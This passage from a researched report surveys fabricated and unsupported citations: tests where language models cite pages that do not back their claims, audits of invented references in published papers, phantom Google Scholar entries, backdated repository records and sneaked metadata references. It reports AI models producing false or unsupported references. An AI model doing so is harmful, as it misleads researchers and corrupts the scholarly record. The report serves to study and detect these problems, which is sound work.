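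Jeong then had a language model judge, from the title and abstract, whether the paper behind each working identifier supported the claim. The judge found no support for 15.9% of 4,649 citations. With a second model as judge, the figure was 10.6%. Jeong calls all of these "wrong-paper" citations, but the judges assessed only support, so the rate includes both links to the wrong paper and links to the intended paper when it doesn't support the claim. In one answer about mRNA vaccines, the model gave a roughly correct efficacy of 91% and named the right trial, but the PubMed ID it gave led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

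Abstracts leave out much of what a paper says, which could make the judges too strict, but a check of 149 citations against the full text gave a similar rate, 16.1%. Human checkers without medical expertise flagged fewer citations and often disagreed with the models, so the true rate remains uncertain. The first judge found full support for only 37% of citations and partial support for 47%.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found a still larger problem with whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. It tested 14 models with web search on 130 general research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But a language model acting as judge found that the cited page supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. Some newer versions did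 worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

This test probably overstates the failure rate, for two reasons. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even if the model meant it only for the last one. Also, when the judge was uncertain about a claim, it marked the claim as unsupported.

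Neither feature easily explains why support fell as the models searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop occurred between 2 and 10 calls. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining many sources. Longer reports may also contain more uncited sentences for the software to assign to a distant citation, which would exaggerate the decline.

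Reading only part of a paper is another likely cause. Wu and colleagues gave the models links to three papers and a claim about each, and asked whether each paper supported its claim. Through the web interfaces, which often stop at the abstract, GPT-5 misjudged at least one claim in 12% of requests, Gemini in 14% and GPT-4o in 18%. When the researchers supplied the full papers, the rates fell to 1%, 3% and 3%. This task is easier than writing a review, because the user has already chosen the paper and the claim.

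## How many fabricated references reach published papers

The tests described so far measure what a language model writes when asked for references. Authors can check or delete a model's suggestions before they publish, so the rates from those tests do not carry over to published papers.

In 2026, two research groups each audited about 2.5 million papers and more than 100 million references, and both found a steep rise in fabricated references starting in mid-2024. In biomedicine, however, one group found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers, while the other estimated about twice that many for August 2025 alone.

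### Looking up each reference

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, dated January 2023 to mid-February 2026, with 125.6 million references (*Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature*, Practical Neurology, 2026). The researchers checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed ID.

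CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes how the software checked references. It retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. Where the two differed, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited work. The reference counted as an error if the work turned up in any of the four, and as fabricated otherwise.

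The 4,046 fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers and accounted for about one in 24,000 of the references checked. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 among papers from January and early February 2026. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers.

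The software's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The researchers did not estimate recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the software missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, objected in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter leaves out considerable detail about its methods, and noted that the validation covered 500 records.

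### Counting the excess

Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so a reference did not need an identifier. Their data come from four repositories and run from January 2020 to August 2025.

| Repository | Papers | References | Excess unmatched rate, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science preprints) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
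| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample of journal articles) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers set aside references without a title (18.2% of the total) and looked up the rest in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of them. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove non-academic sources and re-extract badly parsed titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar. They counted a work that appeared there only as a citation in other papers as real if at least three papers cited it. Without this threshold, a fabricated reference could count as real just because Google Scholar had indexed the paper that contains it.

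Some genuine references still match nothing, and this was already so before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not label any single reference as fabricated. They measure how far the unmatched rate has risen since that month. In simplified form, the method in Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, is:

fabricated references in a month = eligible references that month × (unmatched rate that month − unmatched rate in November 2022)

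A regression estimates the difference in brackets by comparing references to the same journals and conferences, so a shift towards poorly indexed journals does not count as fabrication.

For PubMed Central in August 2025, the difference was 0.27 percentage points. The estimate of 8,140 implies about 3 million eligible references:

3,000,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 8,100

Suppose, for illustration, that the unmatched rate had risen from 1.00% to 1.27%. Of the 3 million references, 38,100 would match nothing. The method would attribute 30,000 of these to ordinary causes and 8,100 to fabrication, but it would not show which references were fabricated. An unmatched reference picked at random would have a 21% chance of being fabricated (0.27 ÷ 1.27).

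By the same calculation, SSRN's 767 references at 1.91% imply only about 40,000 eligible references that month, so its high rate comes from a small base.

The annual total of 146,932 is partly a forecast, because the data stop in August 2025 and the researchers projected the remaining four months with an exponential growth curve. Even if the count had stayed at August's level of 12,738, those months would account for about 51,000, more than a third of the total. The total also appears to count a reference twice when it occurs in both a bioRxiv preprint and the journal version. However, the title search misses fabricated references that pair a real title with invented authors, which lowers the estimate.

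### Why the totals for biomedicine differ

Both groups used the open-access part of PubMed Central, but Topaz and colleagues searched all of it, while Zhao and colleagues searched a tenth. Zhao and colleagues evidently multiplied their result by ten, because their whole sample has only 19.2 million references from nearly six years and could hardly include 3 million from a single month. The smaller sample makes their estimate noisier but explains little of the gap, which remains when both results are expressed as rates. CIDRAP reports 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is roughly 20 times higher.

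The main reason is probably that the audit covered only references with a PubMed ID. A work that does not exist has no PubMed ID, so a reference to it can carry one only if a language model made up a number or matching software attached the wrong one. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 54% of invented works came with no identifier. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's report argues that few journals ask authors for PubMed IDs and that publishers or the archive probably add most of them. If so, the lookup would usually find nothing for an invented work, and the reference would be among the 28.5 million that the audit left out. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe the audit as covering references with either a DOI or a PubMed ID, but that rule would still exclude references with neither.

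The two groups also define fabrication differently. Topaz and colleagues count only references that survive a series of filters, which can remove true cases along with false alarms. Zhao and colleagues count any rise in unmatched references, whatever its cause. For example, very recent papers might be missing from the databases, and authors cited more of those in August 2025 than in 2022. If the unmatched rate from causes other than fabrication had risen by 0.1 percentage points since 2022, the estimate for PubMed Central would fall by more than a third. The unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, and other matching thresholds produced similar trends, which both count against a large rise from other causes.

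### A sample checked by hand

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports an analysis of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, which *Nature*'s news team carried out with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software ranked the publications by how many serious reference problems they had and how closely these resembled the errors that language models make. *Nature* then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference cited a work that the reporters could not find. In 22, the references pointed to genuine publications, and the other 13 were unclear.

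If the rate of 65 in 4,000 publications (1.6%) held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 85,000 to 140,000. The extrapolation also assumes all publishers resemble five large ones, which have more resources for checking than small publishers. The 65 is a minimum, because the software rated a few hundred more publications as carrying some risk and nobody checked those. But the count isn't adjusted for the invalid references that papers already contained before language models.

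As a total for biomedicine, Topaz and colleagues' 4,046 fabricated references is clearly too low, and Zhao and colleagues' 8,140 a month may well be too high. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in about 0.2% of papers from 2025, while *Nature*'s figure is at least 1.6%. Zhao and colleagues' 8,140, which is for August 2025, comes to about 12 fabricated references per 100 papers, given the roughly 66,000 papers a month in Topaz and colleagues' data. If each affected paper had 1.4 of them, as in Topaz and colleagues' audit, about one paper in 12 would be affected. That is hard to reconcile with *Nature*'s figure, even though 1.6% is a minimum. It is also hard to reconcile with another of Zhao and colleagues' own results, that the share of PubMed Central papers in which up to a tenth of references match nothing rose by only 1.4 percentage points over their study period.

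### Conference papers

Researchers have checked computer science conference papers most closely, partly because these papers are easy to download and their authors adopted language models early. They usually use software to compare the references with databases, then check the suspicious ones by hand.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) searched 56,381 papers from eight artificial intelligence and security conferences, and its manual checks took 16 people about a month. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 fabricated references from papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) covered NeurIPS, two similar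 conferences and USENIX Security. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared four conferences in 2021 and 2025. Outside these fields, *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined research on computing education, including the SIGCSE Technical Symposium.

| Count | What it includes | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | No such work, or at least two key details that match no reliable source | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
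| Xu and colleagues | Untraceable works and seriously wrong titles | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Ansari | Fabricated references at NeurIPS | About 1% in 2025 (53 papers) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | At least two references per paper with no such work or a substantially wrong author list | About 5% at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Works missing from the journal or proceedings named | Up to 6% in 2025 |
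| Denny and colleagues | Verifiably invented details, at the SIGCSE symposium | 2.3% in 2026 |

These percentages are not comparable. For NeurIPS 2025, estimates range from about 1% of papers with at least one bad reference to about 5% with at least two, although the stricter threshold should give the lower figure. Much of the difference probably comes from author lists, which neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues checked. Denny and colleagues found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. Thirteen were wholly invented, and 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. Searching by title alone would not catch most of those 17.

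It is clearer that fabricated references are increasing than how common they are. The number of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers with fabricated references rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, and 154 of the 275 came from EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year. At the SIGCSE symposium, fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, though four papers contained 13 of the 17. Badalova and Mayr note that checks of final versions for ACL 2026 found references to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers.

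### Real works that look fabricated

An unmatched reference is often genuine. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers, and people confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of them. They confirmed one in 5% of the papers with a single flagged reference and in 61% of those with four. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 of 2,530 flagged references, and Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 of 464. Without manual checking, each of these counts would have been several times too high.

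*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* shows how badly an audit of references can fail. Its first version, in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models were "phantoms". The software had read the references from PDFs. When a PDF lost the space between a DOI and the text after it, the software treated both as one identifier, which then failed to resolve. Of the 939 supposed phantoms, 208 matched no reference in the surveys and were probably pieces of tables, captions or broken lines.

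The November version takes the same bibliographies from the authors' source files. It found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%, 95% interval 0.08–0.25%), none of them among the original 939. Nine of the 13 were in 16 papers from which the first version had extracted nothing, and it had failed to flag the other four. The manual review also found 19 real works that the databases did not index and 79 blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar items. One author made the final judgements with help from an AI assistant, and no second person checked them.

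This objection applies less to the two large audits. Topaz and colleagues worked from structured reference lists rather than PDFs. Zhao and colleagues took about 70% of their arXiv references from source files, and their subtraction cancels extraction errors that were as common before November 2022 as after it. Still, the 0.14% is about a third of the arXiv rate that Zhao and colleagues found for August 2025. The comparison is rough because the 0.14% comes from only 50 surveys on one subject, and two of them contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references.

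### Language models, paper mills and copying

Several findings suggest that language models are the main cause of the rise. The timing fits, since papers written with the first widely available models would have reached journals from about mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues also estimated language model use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found that subfields with more of it tended to have higher fabrication rates. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The same pattern held for individual papers. However, software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and neither result rules out a third factor, such as haste, that makes authors both use language models and neglect their references.

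Paper mills are another possible cause. Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal that shared two core co-authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. The papers covered subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria, and Topaz and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a paper mill. Mills may well use language models to write their papers, so the two explanations overlap. Naddaf and Quill report that nobody knows how much mills contribute.

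Authors also copy bad references from other papers and from databases. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a well-known machine-learning paper, AugMix, in 16 papers. They traced it to the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference reviews, so authors could make the mistake without using a language model. In a survey by the same researchers, 41.5% of 94 respondents admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Invalid references were also present before language models, at a steady rate of 0.76% to 0.98% of papers a year from 2020 to 2024.

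Sakai and colleagues, Topaz and colleagues and *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* all caution that they cannot establish how any particular reference arose. An author may have taken a fabricated reference in good faith from Google Scholar, which lists a growing number of works found only in other papers' references. Counts of fabricated references can therefore support a claim about language models only for the literature as a whole.

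### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references. In Topaz and colleagues' audit, 91% of affected papers fit this description, while 246 had three or more. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 checked references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which up to 10% of references match nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by 0.1 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points. Readers therefore can't assume that a reference is real because the rest of the bibliography is correct.

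Zhao and colleagues compared papers that cite fabricated works with others from the same month and field. Before 2023, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central than those in the comparison group. By 2025 this gap had largely closed. Small teams and single authors also had higher rates of fabricated references. The arXiv comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers built its author profiles from names alone, which merges people who share a name.

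Fabricated references also credit real people, although their listed authors were 22% less likely than those of genuine references to match any existing profile. The researchers who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those in comparable genuine references, and were slightly more likely to be men. Denny and colleagues found one reference that gives the correct title, conference and DOI of a real paper on AI code generation but names three prominent researchers who did not write it.

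The genuine references in affected papers also favoured prominent authors, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If it holds, language models are shifting citations towards researchers who are already highly cited, and checking whether references exist would not detect the shift.

### What moderators, reviewers and publishers catch

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not audit reference lists. Even so, the manuscripts they rejected had a fabrication rate of 2.2% in August 2025, 4.5 times the rate among those they accepted, presumably because careless references go with other faults. Because they accept most submissions, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references still got through.

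Journals seldom remove fabricated references from the papers they publish. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. This estimate does not include fabricated references that journals kept out by rejecting papers. Only 3,992 of the 9,245 preprints with unmatched references had been published elsewhere by December 2025, and journals may have rejected some of the others.

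Publishers seem to catch many fabricated references by rejecting papers. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many suspicious references in submissions as in published papers, although these figures come from the vendor and count flagged references, not confirmed fabrications. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Peer reviewers probably catch few fake references. Of the 30 reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

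A journal's standing offers limited protection against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, fabrication rates were clearly lower in the tenth of journals with the most influential papers and clearly higher in the bottom tenth. Across the tenths in between, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

Fabricated references usually stay in papers after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. The audit checked for publisher action in February 2026. The yearly rates imply that most of the affected papers had appeared since the start of 2025, so some publishers may not have known about the fabricated references yet.

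Editors also disagree about the remedy. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argue that any paper with a fabricated reference should be retracted. Topaz told Retraction Watch that he would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated references and correct the rest.

Journals can correct a fabricated reference fairly quickly when someone notices it. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dentistry paper had cited him. The reference's title resembled that of one of his preprints, but it listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported it in January 2026 on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and the journal corrected it in March. A co-author explained that a language model had suggested the reference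 and that it had entered the draft by accident.

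## How a paper that does not exist gets a database record

When a journal publishes a paper with a fabricated reference, the software that builds research databases extracts that reference along with the genuine ones. Some databases discard references that match none of their records. Google Scholar may create an entry for the fabricated work, which later readers can mistake for evidence that the work exists.

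### From a reference to an entry

Suppose a nursing paper cites "Sleep Loss and Recall in Ward Nurses", an invented article attributed to Hartmann and Park. Google Scholar finds no document with this title in its index, so it builds a record from the title, authors, year and journal in the reference. The record appears in search results with the label [CITATION] in front of the title. It has a "Cited by" count but no abstract and usually no link, because Google Scholar has not found the article itself.

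A second author then finds the entry and cites the work, or copies the reference from the nursing paper, and the citation count rises. Nobody has to open the article, and a count of 20 doesn't show whether 20 people read the work or 19 copied the first citation.

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay considers Google Scholar's [CITATION] entries a structural weakness, though they have a legitimate purpose. Many stand for real works that Google Scholar cannot reach, such as books that exist only in print. Tay's own blog posts have [CITATION] entries because scholarly papers have cited them. The label therefore doesn't show whether a work is real.

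It is unclear how many papers must cite a work before it gets an entry. Tay suspects that Google Scholar requires several, but Zhao and colleagues set their threshold at three because a single citation might be enough.

A phantom paper's details can also spread beyond Google Scholar through reference managers, academic social networks and library systems. For example, some publishing platforms automatically link each reference to the reader's library. Tay points out that clicking such a link for a phantom paper can open what looks like a normal catalogue record, with an offer to order a copy from another library.

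### A phantom with 43 citations

Tay examined a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar before a Bluesky post drew attention to it. Its supposed authors are real people who had published on related subjects in 2019 and 2020.

Some of the papers that cite the nonexistent paper are dated 2019 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tay concludes that ghost references predate the widespread use of language models and that people can create them without such models, by misremembering a title, merging two similar papers or copying a faulty reference. Tay also cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it.

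The general point is sound, but this phantom paper is weak evidence for it, because the papers that cite it come from very poor sources and Tay concedes that their dates may be wrong. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found a steady rate of invalid references in conference papers from before ChatGPT.

Tay suggests several causes for the 43 citations. Some authors probably found the entry in Google Scholar, and others copied the reference from papers. Language models may have found it on web pages, or invented similar references that Google Scholar's matching software then credited to the same entry. Tay did not work out how many citations came from each cause.

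### The search that confirms itself

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the phantom paper. It answered that the paper existed and gave as its source a page from another journal that had cited the paper. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes found the Bluesky post and identified the paper as fake, but its answer varied with the prompt.

This evidence comes from one phantom paper and a few prompts, so it shows that the loop can occur but not how often. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues describe the same effect for human readers. They examined more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related fields and found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. They were most surprised that a nonexistent article can become easy to find simply because several papers cite it.

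Suppose 100 of 1,000 references are fabricated, and a checker accepts any reference whose title appears somewhere on the web. If the search finds 95% of the real titles and 5% of the fabricated ones, the checker accepts 855 real references and 5 fabricated ones, so about 0.6% of the accepted references are fabricated. That share rises as more of the fabricated titles get database records that the search can find.

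Now suppose that other papers have repeated all the fabricated references, so the search finds 95% of those titles too. The checker accepts 855 real references and 95 fabricated ones. Fabricated references make up 10% of those accepted, the same share as before the check, so the search has provided no information about which references are real.

A better check is to look for the work itself. Naddaf and Quill describe how *Nature*'s reporters opened the link or DOI, then searched the web, and finally looked through the archives of the journal named in the reference. The archive search is the most useful step against a phantom, because citations in other papers cannot add an article to a journal's back issues. An agent can do the same if it has access to the journal's site and its designers tell it not to treat reference lists as evidence.

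### How common citation-only entries are

Zhao and colleagues measured how often papers cite works that can be found in Google Scholar only through other papers. Of the references for which their searches had found no record of the paper itself, they counted as citation-only those that had a [CITATION] entry in Google Scholar or whose exact title appeared in another paper indexed there. The share of citation-only references rose steeply from 2024 in arXiv papers, and from about the middle of that year in bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central.

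Many of these entries must be genuine works, because the charts in the supplement show a rate of roughly 0.6% or more in PubMed Central even in 2022, before authors had ChatGPT. The increase in the rate is therefore more informative than the rate itself.

The rise in [CITATION] entries does not show that authors are copying nonexistent references from one another. The researchers counted an entry even if only one paper mentioned it, so an entry could come entirely from the paper under examination. If authors fabricated more references and nobody copied them, Google Scholar would still gain more of these entries. To show that nonexistent references are spreading, a study would have to count the separate papers that cite each one and record the order in which they appeared. The measurement also can't show whether anybody relied on an entry.

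The phantom paper that Tay examined had 43 citations, so it would have passed the three-citation threshold in the main audit by Zhao and colleagues. An audit with such a threshold therefore misses the most cited phantoms.

### What other databases do with an unmatched reference

Tay compares Google Scholar with four other databases.

| Database | What it does with a reference that matches nothing |
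|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Can create a [CITATION] entry, which appears in ordinary search results with a citation count |
| Scopus | Keeps it as a "secondary document", which users can search separately |
| Web of Science | Keeps it in a separate "Cited Reference Search" |
| OpenAlex | Appears to show only references that match a work in its index |
| Semantic Scholar | Appears to show only references that match a work in its index |

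Literature agents such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind draw on Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or similar sources, so they are unlikely to reach a phantom paper by following citation links. They can still find one cited in a paper they read. Agents that search the open web have less protection. Google Scholar blocks most automated access, so these agents seldom see its [CITATION] entries and are more likely to find pages that repeat the reference.

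Even if a database leaves out unmatched references, a loose matching rule can still link a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title. This creates no record for the nonexistent paper, but it adds a false citation to the real one.

Something similar seems to have happened when the dentistry paper cited Guillaume Cabanac's preprint with the wrong journal and DOI, and Google Scholar still credited the citation to him. The paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Cabanac noticed the mistake because dentists don't usually cite his work, and he could have overlooked a false citation from his own field much more easily.

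### Invented authors with real identifiers

A false paper can also enter the databases with a file and a working DOI. Zenodo is an open repository run by CERN. Anyone with a free account can upload a document there and receive a DOI, according to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*. Zenodo registers these DOIs with DataCite, a DOI registration agency like Crossref.

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) studied the names that language models give to fictional experts. Claude Sonnet 4 chose "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of 30 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "Aris Thorne" in 93%. The researchers then searched academic databases for such names and found a large group of suspicious records.

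The Zenodo search used the names of two journals, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, taken from papers that listed these invented authors. Neither journal is in Crossref, but both have websites that publish PDFs. The sites list real journal serial numbers as their own, one of which belongs to a legitimate Chinese journal, and issue DOIs that no agency has registered.

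The search returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name, uploaded by their authors. The other 1,655 had Zenodo DOIs and no link to a publisher's version. Their stated publication dates ran from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite's timestamps, which uploaders cannot change, show that 99% received their DOIs in March and April 2026.

Researchers often deposit old papers, so a late registration date alone is not suspicious. But these entries also list journals that have no publisher record, and about 25 were uploaded each day for two months, so deliberate backdating is the most likely explanation.

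The evidence that language models invented the authors is weaker. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author even though the search did not include her name. However, she appears on only 77 of the 1,655 records. The tested models did not favour any of the other frequent names, and Brzozowski and Chung attribute those names to the software that produced the papers.

Each of these records describes a journal article that doesn't exist, but they are not phantom records in the strict sense because each one leads to a document. Their false dates could also mislead an agent that tried to avoid machine-written papers by searching only for work from before ChatGPT, since it would accept those dated 2020 or 2021. Because dates can be false, early dates on obscure papers are also poor evidence that a phantom is old.

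By May 2026 Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655, and Brzozowski and Chung found no sign that real papers cited them. OpenAlex could be more exposed. It used to index only works it could match with Crossref records, according to Tay, but it now accepts any work with a recognised identifier, and a DataCite DOI would probably qualify.

Semantic Scholar lists two papers by an invented author, "Elara Voss", a name that OpenAI's models often generate. One has a valid DOI from a conference in North Macedonia. The other lists a false affiliation with Germany's Max Planck institutes and appeared in a journal on a well-known list of predatory publishers. On ResearchGate, a social network for researchers whose pages Google Scholar indexes, Brzozowski and Chung found 436 records with names that AI models often generate. One profile there, verified through a university email address, lists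 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to medical imaging, some with co-authors whose names are typical of different companies' models. The researchers reviewed the records by hand but concede that some of the names may belong to real people.

### References that exist only in the metadata

Even a real paper can have false references in its database record. Crossref does not check the reference lists that publishers deposit, so a publisher can add references that do not appear in the paper. Borrego and Urbano describe one such case. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to document the practice.

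The investigation began with a paper that had been online for less than two months and had 107 citations but only 62 downloads. Google Scholar, which reads references from the papers themselves, showed at most one citation. The gap was especially strange because Google Scholar usually gives the higher count, according to Cabanac, who is quoted in Retraction Watch's *how thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023).

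Most of the extra citations came from three journals of an Indian publisher, Technoscience Academy. The researchers compared the number of references that 3,506 of its articles list on the publisher's site with the number registered at Crossref. For 230 articles, Crossref had 5,978 more references than the site (10,404 against 4,426). These extra references make up 9% of all the references registered for the three journals. One researcher gained 3,103 citations and another gained 1,564.

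Comparing totals can hide part of the problem. One article lists seven references, but Crossref had 47, of which 40 were false. Dimensions had 13 for the same article, which looks like an excess of six, but all 13 were false and the seven real ones were missing. Some of the excess, however, is probably due to carelessness, since the publisher had registered one list of 150 references twice and another of 27 four times.

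Dimensions passed on only part of the false data, at least 1,016 extra references across 120 articles. It also lost at least 24,712 of 60,635 genuine references, or 41%, according to the study's table. The study's summary gives the loss as 56%, and Retraction Watch repeats this, but that figure mistakenly counts the references Dimensions held as the ones it lost.

In a second, much larger case, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) found 80,205 such references in the metadata of the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*, all to papers in the same journal. According to Times Higher Education's *Open-access journal sanctioned over metadata ‘manipulations’* (2025), 2,782 papers benefited, and one gained 6,059 citations. Some of the cited papers were only six days older than the papers that supposedly cited them. The journal blamed a clerical error. Crossref,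 which had worked with the researchers, concluded that the manipulation was intentional.

Crossref responded more firmly in the second case than in the first. In 2023 its head of member outreach, Ginny Hendricks, called the practice "really dodgy" but told Retraction Watch that Crossref had only ever expelled one member for cause. In the second case Crossref barred the publisher from registering further records and began revoking its membership.

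No one knows how common the practice is. Crossref's *Finding sneaked references in the scholarly literature* reports no evidence of a large-scale problem, but the 2025 study found more than a million papers with at least five more references in their metadata than in their bibliographies. Most of these need not involve fraud, because a publisher can register a list twice by mistake, and software can miss references when reading a PDF.

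Checking a paper's metadata only when the paper first appears would not stop the practice, because the publisher can resubmit the metadata at any time. A literature agent could check a highly cited work by opening a few of the papers that supposedly cite it and looking for it in their reference lists.

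## Unreliable papers that do exist, and how well they can be detected

Papers with invented data are harder to catch than fabricated references. They can pass every check described so far, because their records and references may all be genuine. A thorough search can usually show whether a work exists, but no database records whether the patients in a study existed or anyone ran the experiment. Readers have to judge from the text, images, data and circumstances of publication, and honest papers can look suspicious on any of these.

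### How a paper mill works

Paper mills need to produce manuscripts quickly, so they probably write many of them from templates. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes prewritten sentences in which the mill changes only the technical terms. A text about one gene in stomach cancer can then be reused for another gene in liver cancer.

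The price of a place in the author list depends on the position and the journal's impact factor, according to *How to fight fake papers*. Some paper mills also sell citations to their own products, as *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* notes. These citations appear in the citing papers, so a research knowledge graph records them correctly.

*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collects 18,710 text advertisements for authorship from seven businesses in seven countries. Sellers repeat and revise their offers, so the dataset contains 51,812 dated prices for 20,598 positions. The median asking price is $788 for first author and $420 for fifth. A mill that sold the first five positions at the median prices would take in about $3,000 per article.

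The researchers chose businesses whose advertisements were easy to collect, so these medians may not hold for the whole market. They also did not trace the advertisements to published papers. Mills often change an article's text or journal before publication, and one of the seven businesses added 17,763 fake offers to its website after noticing that researchers were watching.

Paper mills also need journals that will accept their manuscripts. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, looked for cooperating editors at *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor of each article. They flagged editors who had accepted far more articles that later drew retractions or critical comments than chance would explain, and authors who sent their papers unusually often to those editors. The 45 flagged editors had handled 1.3%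 of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. That share was bound to be high because the editors were chosen partly by their retractions. Stronger evidence is that one group of editors, active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another.

Brokers place manuscripts in journals for a fee. One broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Archived copies of its website show 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Scopus later removed 13 (33%) of the 39 journals it had indexed that were on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all active journals in Scopus. ARDA dropped several of the removed journals from its list and added new ones. The articles often don't fit the journals' subjects. For example, one on roasting hazelnuts appeared in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

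### How many there are

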